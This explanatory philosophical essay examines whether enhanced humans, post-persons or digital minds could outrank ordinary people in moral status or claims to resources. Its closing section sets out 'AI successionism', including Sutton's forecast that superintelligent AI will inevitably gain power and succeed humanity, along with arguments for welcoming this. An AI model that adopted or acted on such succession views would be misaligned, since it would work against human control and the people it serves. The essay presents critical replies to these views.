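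His argument does establish the weaker claim that if beings with a higher moral status existed, people who believe in respecting moral status could not consistently refuse to recognise it merely because doing so would be bad for them. On the view Terrill describes, for example, post-persons would have greater immunity from sacrifice than ordinary people, so ordinary people might be the ones to die in an emergency.

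One of his two reassurances to ordinary people is that beings with better moral capacities would be more likely to do what they ought to, and might even be generous enough to save ordinary people at their own expense. Such generosity might help. But if ordinary people really had a lower status, reliable morality would not necessarily protect them, because a perfectly moral post-person could sacrifice them whenever morality allowed it.

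Terrill also suggests strengthening protections now for beings with partial status, in case ordinary people ever join them. He cites the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's principle against cruelty, which forbids killing or hurting beings that can feel unless a being of stronger moral status has no other feasible way to achieve its goals. Laboratories already kill mice on roughly this ground. The same exception could let enhanced beings kill or hurt ordinary people who had only partial status, so those people would probably want a better principle.

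### Equal status without equal liberty

Even if Buchanan is right that no enhancement can give anyone a higher moral status than a person has, ordinary people could still lose much of their freedom. Children have full moral status, yet they are under their parents' control. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether ordinary adults could end up in a similar position.

*Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008), the introduction to the collection containing Wikler's chapter, summarizes his argument. People who believe in equality know that mental abilities are unequal. They claim only that all competent adults should have the same civic status, and most of them accept restrictions on adults who are not competent. The law may bar such adults from voting and from some financial decisions, and may even limit their freedom of movement. Wikler imagines a large population of enhanced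 people who are as far above a normally intelligent adult as that adult is above someone the law now treats as incompetent. He tentatively concludes that in some circumstances the enhanced might have a duty to restrict ordinary adults for their own good.

Wikler's argument rests on the idea that competence depends partly on how demanding a society is. He contrasts farms with cities. A man who cannot manage a tenancy agreement, a bank account and a bus timetable may get on well on his family's farm. If he moves to a large city, he may need someone to manage his affairs, even though nothing about him has changed. Unenhanced people might likewise need someone to manage their affairs in an enhanced society.

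Suppose most people in the town are enhanced and the ordinary woman wants to borrow $200,000 to buy a house. The usual loan contract there has nine hundred linked clauses, which adjust the payments to forecasts of the borrower's income, the weather and the price of timber. Enhanced borrowers can read it in ten minutes. Because the contract measures risk precisely, lenders charge 4 per cent interest on it. A contract simple enough for the ordinary woman to follow would cost her 6 per cent, which is $4,000 more in the first year.

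She chooses the cheaper contract and studies it for a week, but does not notice that two late payments in a wet spring allow the lender to take the house. The spring is wet, she pays late twice, and the lender sues. A judge who enforced the contract would hold her to terms she could not have understood. If the judge cancelled it, lenders would stop offering such contracts to people like her. The judge might therefore declare her incompetent to borrow and appoint a guardian to sign for her. A court today might do the same for an adult who could not understand an ordinary loan.

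Wikler distinguishes two accounts of who qualifies for full civic status. A relativistic account makes status depend on how a person compares with others, so an ordinary person can lose it because her neighbours have improved. A threshold account grants it to everyone who reaches a set level of ability, which protects her only if that level stays fixed. If the threshold is the ability to cope with the normal business of adult life, the enhanced can raise it by making that business harder.

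*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, a paper on protecting people from threats posed by neurotechnology, says that advanced societies seem to require increasing mental capacities to manage complex processes. This is plausible for people who run power grids or regulate banks, but technology often hides complexity from everyone else. A satellite navigation system is far harder to design than a paper map, but it makes an unfamiliar city easier to cross. Enhanced engineers could make many tasks simpler for ordinary people if they had a reason to.

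Today, too, failing to understand a contract does not by itself make someone incompetent. Millions of people have pensions whose terms they could not explain. They hire advisers, rely on regulators to ban unfair terms, or trust that a large company will not seriously cheat them. As Fogal and Schwan explain in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, doctors likewise presume that adult patients can make their own medical decisions, and involve a surrogate only if there is good evidence that a patient can't. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to help people make their own decisions wherever possible.

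The ordinary woman could therefore hire an enhanced adviser to read the nine hundred clauses. She could not check the advice line by line, just as she cannot check her surgeon's work, but she could ask for a second opinion and dismiss an adviser who served her badly, which she could not do with a guardian. The town could also let her choose the plain contract and pay the extra $4,000. Wikler's argument is fairly weak for loans, because simple and complex contracts can both be available. It is stronger where everyone has to use the same system, as they do with elections and taxes.

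Equal moral status would still limit what a guardian could do. Restrictions of the kind Wikler describes have to be for the ward's own good, so the guardian could stop the ordinary woman from signing a ruinous loan but could not sell her kidneys to pay for a bridge. This protection distinguishes a person under guardianship from a being with a lower moral status. But it would be little comfort to her if, as an adult, she needed permission to buy a house.

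### Gentzel's liberal reply

In 2023 the philosopher Michael Gentzel answered Wikler with what he called the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He accepts that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that it allows enhanced people to do the same to ordinary adults. He thinks liberalism could be valuable if enhancement increased existing inequalities, because it would protect the civil liberties of disenfranchised people.

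A liberal needs to explain why one restriction is permissible and the other is not. The best explanation is that people have a right to run their own lives because they can form plans and act on them, even if someone else could do it better. If worse judgement were enough to lose this right, the country's best investors would already be entitled to take control of everyone else's savings. An ordinary adult who can plan a career and keep a household going does not lose those abilities because her neighbours plan better.

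Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, shows why this explanation cannot rely on results. The standard view is that adults may override children's choices because children lack certain capacities. But if the purpose is to protect children from the consequences of choosing badly, it is unclear why adults should be free to make the same mistakes. A liberal who defends adult freedom on the grounds that adults usually choose well has no answer if enhanced people turn out to choose much better. It would be safer to say that adults are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly.

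There is also a practical argument. John Stuart Mill, the classical liberal whom Hughes quotes, thought that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An enhanced guardian might understand a loan perfectly and still not know how much the ordinary woman wants a house near her sister. But a mind that had read every message she ever sent might predict her wishes better than she could, and then the only argument left for letting her decide would be that her life is her own.

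Gentzel's conclusion is convincing if Wikler means that people lose their rights simply by falling behind, but less so if ordinary adults can no longer handle the tasks that daily life depends on. The man from the farm had plans too, and few people think a city does wrong by giving him help he did not ask for. To protect the ordinary woman, a liberal would have to limit the majority's freedom to redesign those tasks, which is awkward for a theory that normally lets people make whatever agreements they like.

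Ordinary people would also need enhanced officials to apply the liberal principle honestly. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues consider the danger that unequal access to enhancement would create a politically skilled elite that served its own interests. They argue that enhancement could also strengthen the qualities that make good citizens, such as tolerance and willingness to debate with opponents. It could, but this would take different changes from those that increase intelligence, and parents who want their children to get into law school may not pay for both.

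### A liberal state with two classes

Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, asks whether a decent government could maintain equal rights as the gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people widened. He assumes unusually favourable conditions, in which enhancements are safe, affordable and available to everyone, and the government forces nobody to use them. Many citizens still refuse them because they distrust scientists and officials, much as some people refused vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over several generations, the families that accept enhancement become healthier, cleverer and richer, while many of the others fall into an underclass.

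Bognar thinks the two classes could still have equal political rights and civil liberties. Many countries already have large inequalities in health without corresponding inequalities in rights. He also rejects the idea that the state could treat refusal as a sign of incompetence. People who resist evidence are behaving irrationally, but they have made an autonomous choice, and overriding it would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion.

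This answers a government that wants to enhance people against their will, but not Wikler's question, which would arise later, when the grandchildren of people who refused enhancement tried to live in a society that enhanced people had designed. Bognar says that differences between individuals should not affect their legal and political equality as long as everyone can take part in social and political life, but an enhanced majority might make that condition impossible to meet.

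Bognar reaches a more uncomfortable conclusion about wealth and opportunity. Some liberals think justice requires the state to compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. He finds that, on one reading of this view, the state would owe nothing to people who refused the enhancements, since they could have had them. That seems right for an adult who turns down an enhancement for himself. It is much less plausible for his daughter, who cannot compete for good jobs because of a decision he made before she was born, and most of the underclass would be people like her.

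Other egalitarians care less about who owns what than about whether some citizens dominate others. They would expect the enhanced to turn their advantages into lasting political power regardless of the constitution. Bognar accepts this prediction for the sake of argument and finds that the government still faces a dilemma. If it restricts enhancement, it sides with one group's beliefs about how to live, which liberal governments are not supposed to do. If it leaves people alone, it allows a ruling class to form.

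### Cooperation that ordinary people cannot join

Buchanan himself worried that enhanced people might develop ways of cooperating that excluded everyone else. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) restates the worry as one of five ways in which some people's enhancement could harm others. Ordinary adults usually think it permissible to have democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand and in which children may not vote. If that is permissible, beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might be entitled to replace present institutions with their own, even though ordinary people could not take part in them.

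The town council could do this without taking away anyone's rights. Suppose it now meets on Tuesday evenings to discuss six proposals. The enhanced residents replace the meeting with an electronic exchange in which they bargain over five hundred linked proposals and settle them within a minute. The ordinary woman may still speak and vote, but the council has decided everything before she finishes reading the first page. Gentzel's argument does not help her, because nobody has interfered with her private decisions or declared her incompetent.

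Douglas describes the unenhanced person's loss as an increase in her liability to permissible harm. It would be wrong for her neighbours to shut her out of politics today. If they were enhanced and their new abilities made this permissible, her position would be weaker even though her moral status had not changed.

However, the comparison with existing exclusions does not clearly show that the change would be permissible. Children can take part when they grow up. Some disabled adults will never be able to, but their neighbours did not exclude them by abolishing a system they already took part in. The enhanced residents would be taking away a working council that the ordinary woman understands, and they would need a stronger justification for that than for setting up a complicated institution where none existed.

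They might point to the benefits of enhancement. Douglas notes that it could lower prices, speed up science and help societies deal with pandemics and climate change, and that unenhanced people would share in these gains. He concludes that the possible harms to others are not obviously a decisive reason against it. The new council might well repair the roads sooner and halve the ordinary woman's taxes. She would be better off in most respects, but she would have no say in how her town was run.

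The town could compromise by using the fast exchange for routine business and keeping the Tuesday meeting for taxes, schools and changes to the voting rules. The enhanced residents would then have to explain their plans in terms the ordinary woman could follow and give her time to consider them. If Buchanan is right about her status, they owe her a justification for what they impose on her, which is a good reason to keep the meeting. His threshold does not determine how many decisions they should delay for her sake, or what she could do if they stopped attending.

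## The view that some descendants would rank above ordinary persons

Buchanan's threshold keeps ordinary people equal to their enhanced descendants only if there is no higher threshold. Jeff McMahan and Nicholas Agar think there might be one, and both have tried to work out what it would mean for the people below it. Neither needs to assume that enhanced beings would be cruel, and Agar's most troubling conclusion is about beings that always do what is right.

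### McMahan's supra-persons

If nobody may ever sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, no being could be better protected than a person. McMahan replies in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that hardly anyone believes in such complete protection. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person, but they would allow it if nothing else could stop someone from murdering a very large number of others.

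McMahan also argues that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. If torture is wrong whatever is at stake, there must be a line between torture and merely harsh treatment. The mildest act of torture would hurt the victim only very slightly more than an act just short of that line. An official would be allowed to commit the lesser act to prevent a catastrophe, but not to commit the mildest torture to prevent a far worse one. He thinks that such a small difference between the acts cannot matter so much. An absolute ban on killing the innocent has the same problem, because some victims will only just fail to count as innocent.

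If he is right, inviolability is a matter of degree, measured by how much must be at stake before killing a being becomes permissible. People's behavior suggests that animals have very little of it, since people kill them for food that tastes only slightly better. Most people would also think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save one human. Adult humans have far stronger protection, but it isn't absolute, so another being could have more.

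McMahan defines supra-persons as beings whose psychological capacities exceed those of ordinary humans by more than ordinary humans exceed the most capable animals. He adds that they would be capable of greater well-being and live longer. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees someone may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about 1,000 others from murder. His suggestions for the other cases are as follows.

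| Who would die | Who would survive as a result | How many must be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary people | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary people | Perhaps 1,100 or 2,000 |

If 900 supra-persons are enough where 1,000 ordinary people would be needed, each supra-person counts for 1,000 ÷ 900, or about 1.11 ordinary people. With 950, the figure is about 1.05. The last row instead shows the strength of the victim's right not to be killed. A supra-person's right would be between 1.1 and 2 times as strong as an ordinary person's.

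The lower number of supra-persons may have nothing to do with status. McMahan stipulates that they live longer and better lives, so a rescuer might give them priority because each has more to lose. DeGrazia explained the choice in his lifeboat case the same way.

McMahan's figures also reduce an ordinary person's protection surprisingly little. By definition, supra-persons are further above ordinary people than ordinary people are above chimpanzees. Most people would accept the death of one chimpanzee to save one human, yet McMahan still requires about 900 supra-persons to be in danger before anyone may kill an ordinary person. In the town described earlier, the ordinary woman would lose protection only in emergencies that threatened at least 900 but fewer than 1,000 supra-persons, and she might never face one. Either the comparison with animals is a good guide and she would have far less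 protection than this, or it is a bad guide and gives little support to ranking supra-persons above her at all.

McMahan suggests that all normal supra-persons might share one status above a second threshold. He says "normal" because a severely impaired supra-person might have the same mental abilities as an ordinary adult human. Most people think that a severely impaired human outranks a chimpanzee with similar abilities. If they applied the same rule here, the impaired supra-person would outrank the ordinary adult, who could reasonably ask for a justification.

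### New capacities that might matter

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities persons already have would not raise anyone's status. A higher status would require a new capacity. Self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when simpler animal capacities developed together, so further enhancement might produce another new capacity. He admits that such a capacity is hard to imagine, but offers two examples.

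One example is free will in the strong, "libertarian" sense, which many people have thought separates humans from animals. Many philosophers now believe that humans don't have it. If supra-persons did, they would have the trait that people had believed made humans special. The other example is an ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. This would be better than empathy, which many philosophers consider important for acting morally.

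The example of free will creates a difficulty for McMahan. If strong free will is what makes a being inviolable and humans lack it, humans were never inviolable. If humans are inviolable without it, something else must make them so, and it is unclear why free will should add anything.

Direct experience of other minds is a better example because people can see how it would help. A supra-person who felt the ordinary woman's toothache exactly as she did would not have to guess how bad it was. But this would make the supra-person a better judge of what to do, and Buchanan could give the same answer he gave DeGrazia, that better moral agents deserve more admiration but not a stronger right to life.

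McMahan concedes that his speculations "prove nothing". He thinks they show only that a higher status is conceivable, and that the opposite view, on which the ranking happens to stop at humans, "seems too congenial to be true". Humans have good reason to check a congenial belief carefully, but its congeniality is not evidence that it is false, since people also find it congenial to believe that murder is wrong.

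### Agar on thresholds and indescribable statuses

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar distinguishes improving how someone behaves from raising that person's moral status. A drug that made the man with altered genes kinder would improve his behaviour, but Agar is interested in changes that would entitle the man to better treatment.

Such changes would be possible if personhood were a weak threshold rather than a strong one, so that a large enough gain in ability could still raise status. Agar's example of weak thresholds is a language school that uses a test to place students in introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. One intermediate student may have barely escaped the introductory class and another may have just missed the advanced one, but they attend the same lessons. Existing people might all have equal status in the same way, which would not rule out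 a higher status.

The example shows that a higher status is possible, but the school has an advanced class because somebody decided to run one. The philosopher Stan Husi thinks strong thresholds are implausible in themselves, and Gray (discussed below) uses his argument to support Agar. If a being loses enough of a capacity, it drops below the threshold and its status changes enormously, yet gaining the same amount is supposed to make no difference. Husi wants a compelling reason for this asymmetry. But many things work this way. For example, a bridge just strong enough to carry its traffic becomes useless if it loses half its strength, while doubling its strength doesn't help the drivers.

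Agar replies to Buchanan that beings cannot adequately describe a status they lack. If a status depends on a way of thinking, a being that properly understood that way of thinking could do it, at least haltingly, and so would already have the status. He compares this with understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. Someone who really understands the theorem can produce the main steps of its proof, not just state it. Similarly, a being just below a higher status might notice that its kind suffered more often than another kind, but never grasp the justification.

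This explains why ordinary people might miss the details, but not why they could say nothing useful. People often understand what an ability is for without having it. A man blind since birth can know that sight lets others detect distant objects, and why this helps them drive. McMahan's description of sharing another person's experiences is informative in the same way.

Since ordinary people could not judge the matter themselves, Agar thinks they should defer to sincere beings who reason better. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because mathematicians do. But mathematicians can offer him a simple check: a third is 0.333 recurring, and three times that is 0.999 recurring. They also gain nothing from the answer. A post-person who claimed to outrank everyone else would gain a great deal, and ordinary people who could not follow its reasons could not tell whether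 the claim was a real discovery or an excuse. Agar's requirement of sincerity does not help much, because many people who ranked themselves above others have been sincere.

### The argument from rocks, animals and persons

Deferring to enhanced beings would settle nothing unless someone could predict what they would conclude. Agar makes the prediction in three steps:

1. Practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do, can always improve. Nobody could know more English than all its speakers put together, but there is always more mathematics to discover, and Agar thinks practical reasoning resembles mathematics in this respect.
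2. The range of mental ability that people already know about contains three moral statuses. Rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more.
3. It would be surprising if the vast range above human ability contained no further status, so enhanced beings would probably recognise one.

He compares his argument with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He considers his the stronger because he generalises from three statuses, while scientists who think that life exists elsewhere generalise from one inhabited planet.

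Three statuses are still a very small sample, and a rock's status of zero hardly belongs in it. Agar counts zero as a status because it makes sense to ask whether to save a rock or a person, unlike asking whether to save a person or the concept of roundness. But a rock has no moral claims. Without zero, the evidence consists of two statuses and the single step between them.

The known steps also differ from the one Agar predicts in that each adds a new kind of ability. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can act on reasons. Agar's next step would come from improving practical reasoning, which persons already have. His examples are therefore closer to McMahan's suggestion that a new capacity might raise status than to the idea that better reasoning would.

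Another weakness is that persons drew up the ranking and put themselves at the top. Nobody has observed a moral status the way astronomers observe a planet, which exists whatever they believe about it. People who believe in higher statuses often say that only conceit makes humans think they are the highest. If so, conceit may also have made humans rank themselves above sheep. Someone who distrusts human judgement about the top of the ranking needs a reason to trust it about the rest. DeGrazia tentatively holds that all beings capable of feeling have the same status, and if he is right, Agar's prediction loses its main support.

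The argument would also apply to post-persons. If three statuses make a fourth likely, four should make a fifth even more likely, and post-persons would have to accept a lower rank too. Agar could accept this, and Terrill lists an endless series of statuses among the possibilities. But every new group would then have the same reason to expect superiors, however able its members were. Agar calls the argument moderately strong. He is right that nobody can rule out higher statuses, but the argument seems too weak to show that they are likely.

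### What well-behaved post-persons could do

Fukuyama and the three lawyers feared that posthumans would oppress people. Agar assumes instead that post-persons would recognise everyone's moral status correctly, never abuse their power and treat ordinary people exactly as they deserved. Ordinary people would then have no complaint against the post-persons, only about the earlier decision to create them. Agar compares this with a government that shares out the farmland left after climate change with perfect fairness. People who still went hungry would have a complaint against whoever had caused the shortage.

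McMahan's examples are what Agar calls supreme emergencies, in which someone sacrifices a few to prevent a disaster. Such emergencies are rare, and ordinary people might accept the small extra risk in exchange for cheaper goods and better science. Agar is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which someone sacrifices a being to gain a great benefit. Humans constantly do this to animals, for food and for medical research, but don't allow it with other humans. For example, a researcher may not give a healthy man a fatal disease, however much she would learn.

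Agar considers two explanations for this protection. If persons have it because they are capable of practical reasoning, the arrival of post-persons would change nothing. If they have it because nobody else involved has a higher status, they would lose it as soon as post-persons appeared. He prefers the second explanation because people already sacrifice lower beings to benefit higher ones, such as when they feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments for human diseases on rhesus monkeys.

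These cases fit the explanation based on reasoning just as well, since neither a carrot nor a monkey can justify its actions to anyone. None of them shows a being losing its protection because something better arrived. Agar's preferred explanation also has an odd implication. Before there were any persons, some species of ape may have had the highest status on Earth. Its members would have been protected against being sacrificed for others, and would have lost this protection when the first persons evolved, even though nothing about the apes had changed.

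If Agar is right, however, the consequences could be terrible. Researchers use monkeys because monkeys are similar to humans, and post-persons who had developed from humans might find ordinary people ideal for studying post-person diseases. They might also find uses for people that nobody can now predict, as humans found uses for many things that apes ignored. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into material for thought. That could include human brains and bodies.

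Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replied that weak thresholds separate broad bands of ability, so the appropriate treatment for each band is likely to be very different, just as introductory and intermediate Spanish students need very different lessons. But in McMahan's figures, beings above a second threshold count for only slightly more than ordinary people, so a large gap in status would need its own argument.

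Agar also doubts that post-persons would repay ordinary people for their losses. He expects them to meet all their own needs before they help anyone else, as humans do with animals. Monkeys help researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Builders would not use a new technique to make stimulating homes for sheep while people needed houses.

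Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, or to attempt any enhancement that risked creating them, because their needs would take priority over everyone else's and nobody has a duty to bring such needs into existence. He thinks the harm would be so bad that a moderate probability is enough to justify prevention, and he does not claim that it is certain.

### Compensation and the spread of immunity

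Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. He calls the harm discussed earlier a "meta-harm" because it is a greater liability to permissible harm, not an actual injury.

Douglas's main objection is that Agar forgets his own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, so Agar should compare post-persons with humans who treated animals only in justified ways. It is not clear that such humans would make animals worse off overall. That would depend on how much compensation morality requires people to give the animals they harm, which Agar does not discuss.

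Post-persons could not compensate someone who had died in an experiment, but they could compensate everyone in advance for the risk. Suppose that their medicine gave each ordinary person ten more years of life, while their experiments killed one in ten thousand. If each victim lost forty years, the average loss would be about a day and a half of life per person. Most people would be far better off, though they might still object that nobody had asked them. Douglas has shown that Agar's examples do not rule out a bargain like this, but he has not shown that post-persons would owe ordinary people one.

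Douglas also argues that other benefits can outweigh uncompensated harms. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world that contains all the present animals but no persons. Creating persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the new people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that creating them would be wrong. The lives of post-persons might be richer still. If existing people became post-persons, they would benefit too, because others could no longer sacrifice them so easily.

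The observer in this example has nothing to lose, but townspeople deciding whether to allow such enhancements would, like the animals, have something at stake. A person may be entitled to refuse a sacrifice that an impartial observer would recommend, just as she may keep both her kidneys when a stranger needs one. Douglas gives a good reason to doubt that creating post-persons must be wrong, but ordinary people could accept his reasoning and still decline to create them.

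In his 2013 paper on supra-personal moral status, Douglas also argued that even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity among beings need not get worse. Humans already have a great deal of immunity, while mice have hardly any. Someone who accepts this inequality would have to explain why another one, with post-persons at the top, would be unjust.

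Terrill reports Douglas's related suggestion that moral status may be a positional good, one whose value depends on how much of it others have. A place in a queue is positional because a person near the front is worse off if others step in ahead of her. On McMahan's figures, immunity is only partly positional. The threshold for sacrificing the ordinary woman to save other ordinary people would still be 1,000, and she would have less protection only when supra-persons were in danger.

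The philosopher Michael Hauskeller rejected both parts of Agar's argument in 2013. He saw no sufficient reason to expect enhanced people to have a higher moral status, and he denied that creating them would be wrong even if they did. He thought talk of moral status was mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. Saying that a rock has no status, for example, means that it cannot feel or think, so nobody can hurt it. If status is shorthand for capacities, Agar has a serious problem, because someone who predicts a higher status should say which capacity it stands for and what treatment that capacity calls for, and Agar holds that ordinary people cannot adequately describe that capacity.

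Buchanan, who doubts that post-persons are possible, added that their arrival might even leave ordinary people better off overall. If post-persons were as morally enlightened as DeGrazia imagined, they might solve many human problems and respect people's wish to run their own lives. Ordinary people would no longer rank highest, but they might have no right to keep that rank.

### The argument that less vulnerable beings have weaker claims

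Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, proposes that the more easily a being can suffer harm, the higher its moral status. Enhanced people might be able to turn down their own pain, fear or grief, using devices that act on particular brain cells. They would then rank below everyone else, which reverses the usual ranking.

Gray supports this with two cases. In the first, a patient needs an organ, and two hospitals each have a donor, but only one hospital uses anaesthetics. It would clearly be better to take the organ from the donor who will feel less, and Gray argues that a post-person who could switch off pain is like that donor. In the second, a ship is sinking. Gray thinks enhanced passengers should board the lifeboats last, partly because they would feel neither terror nor the cold of the water. They would also have had fuller lives than ordinary passengers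 of the same age.

The hospital case shows a reason to choose the donor who will suffer less, but not that this donor has a lower moral status. A patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing, yet her right not to be killed is as strong as before. The ship case is less convincing because the worst thing about drowning is usually death, not fear or cold. An enhanced passenger who could otherwise expect another three hundred years would lose more than most.

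Gray's principle also implies that a mouse should have a higher status than a person, because it is more vulnerable. Gray replies that animals probably have less rich inner lives and cannot feel the deepest kinds of sadness and loss, and that if this is false, raising their status might not be so bad. But if a richer inner life raises a being's status, it should also raise the status of post-persons, whose inner lives Gray accepts might be more valuable than those of ordinary people.

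Gray also mentions Jo Cameron, a real 71-year-old woman who felt little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. Few people would think she mattered less than her neighbours. Gray could answer that status changes only when someone becomes less vulnerable in many ways at once, though that leaves open how many ways are enough.

The remaining argument is that two beings with the same status can have unequal claims because one has more at stake. This protects ordinary people whenever they would suffer more than their enhanced neighbours, but it could badly disadvantage them if other beings stood to gain more.

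### Minds that gain more from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish two ways a mind running on computers could have a stronger claim than a human. A "super-patient" would have a higher moral status, so its headache would count for more than an equally bad human headache. A "super-beneficiary" would be better than any human at turning resources into well-being. Its headache would count the same as anyone else's, but the money that cured one human headache might cure a hundred of its own.

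The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick thought this was a problem for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, because it seemed to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the problem real. Their argument doesn't need a threshold above personhood, so even if Buchanan is right about moral status, ordinary people could still lose most of what they have.

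"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might outdo humans, several of which concern resources. Such minds could copy themselves quickly and would not need housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Even if each of those months counted for only a hundredth of a human month, the digital minds would have the stronger claim to the energy, by 1.2 to 1. They might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, though the extra speed would require more hardware.

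Other possibilities depend on what makes a life go well. If pleasure is what matters, humans are poorly designed, because hunger and boredom limit how long they can enjoy anything. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pains.

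Engineers could make a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist. If satisfying preferences is what matters, this mind would be well off without any further effort, but many people would doubt that its life was going well. Very strong preferences raise another problem, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different minds' desires. Shulman and Bostrom also consider goods such as friendship and achievement, which a tireless mind with a perfect memory might have more of. They think it would be a coincidence if a human-sized mind were the most efficient at producing well-being.

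Most of this assumes that digital minds could have experiences, or could matter morally without them. If the built mind in the town felt nothing and had no moral standing, there would be no reason to give it more electricity for its own sake. But the nine possibilities depend on more than one theory of well-being, so someone who rejects one or two of them still has to address the rest.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one being outweighing a human with many beings doing so together. Their definition of a super-beneficiary describes an individual, but fast copying only produces a large group. A large country needs more food than a village, but none of its citizens benefits more from a loaf of bread than a villager does. The objection is correct, and it matters in practice because a limit on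 copying could stop digital minds from outweighing humans by sheer number, but would do nothing about a single mind that gained a thousand times more than a human from the same electricity.

Most people are not utilitarians and don't think the ordinary woman has to give her house to whoever would enjoy it most. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, but they argue that familiar rules about equal treatment would cause trouble even without utilitarianism. Suppose the town has 1,000 human residents and divides $20 million a year equally among them, so each receives $20,000. If the built mind then makes 99,000 copies of itself and each copy has an equal claim, everyone receives about $200, which might be enough for the copies to live on but not for the humans. Dividing the money according to need would be no better for the humans if the same sum could keep one of them alive for a day or a digital mind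 for a year.

The town could avoid this by favouring humans. States already give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. Favouring members of the community might still include the built mind, since it could have worked in the town for years. A limit on copying is easier to defend. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely restrict that too.

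Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is to give super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. But humans would have as much as they have today only if total resources grew 10,000-fold, and with much less growth they would starve. Even with enough growth, super-beneficiaries who were strict utilitarians would have a reason to take the last 0.01 per cent, since they would gain more from it than humans would lose.

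## The view that better successors may take humanity's place

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to leave humans at least a small share of the world's resources. Other writers would accept a future without any humans if the beings who replaced them were better or had better lives. Critics call this view "AI successionism". It can involve three claims, each of which needs its own support: that successors will probably take over, that it is acceptable for humans to let them, and that humans should welcome the change or even arrange it.

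Someone can accept the first claim and still dislike the prospect. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at a large company and expects a superintelligence to rule over humans permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he sees no way to stop it and is more afraid that everyone will die.

Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out many people who reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species. These people want the posthumans to be transformed humans, such as human minds copied onto computers. The town described earlier could lose its last ordinary resident under either view, but under the second, some of today's residents might still be there in another form.

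### Moravec, Sutton and the forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children. He expected them to work for people at first and then become independent, while humans faded away like elderly parents. He thought people could be proud of such descendants.

Comparing succession to children inheriting their parents' house makes it sound gentler than it might be. The parents would have died whatever their children did. Humanity has no natural lifespan, because babies replace the people who die, so machines that took over from a healthy species would be more like children who made their parents move out in middle age.

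Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial, error and reward), made a more explicit forecast in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
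3. They will go on past the human level to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth reason is the weakest. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans rarely govern the rest. The first reason is also weaker than it seems, since countries without a shared worldview still agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Banning superintelligence would be much harder, because a country that cheated might gain a great deal.

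Sutton accepted that succession could go well or badly, but encouraged people to think positively about it. He said people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship was little comfort, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He wanted AIs to have good values, as parents want their children to be honest. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but agreed that any change should be voluntary.

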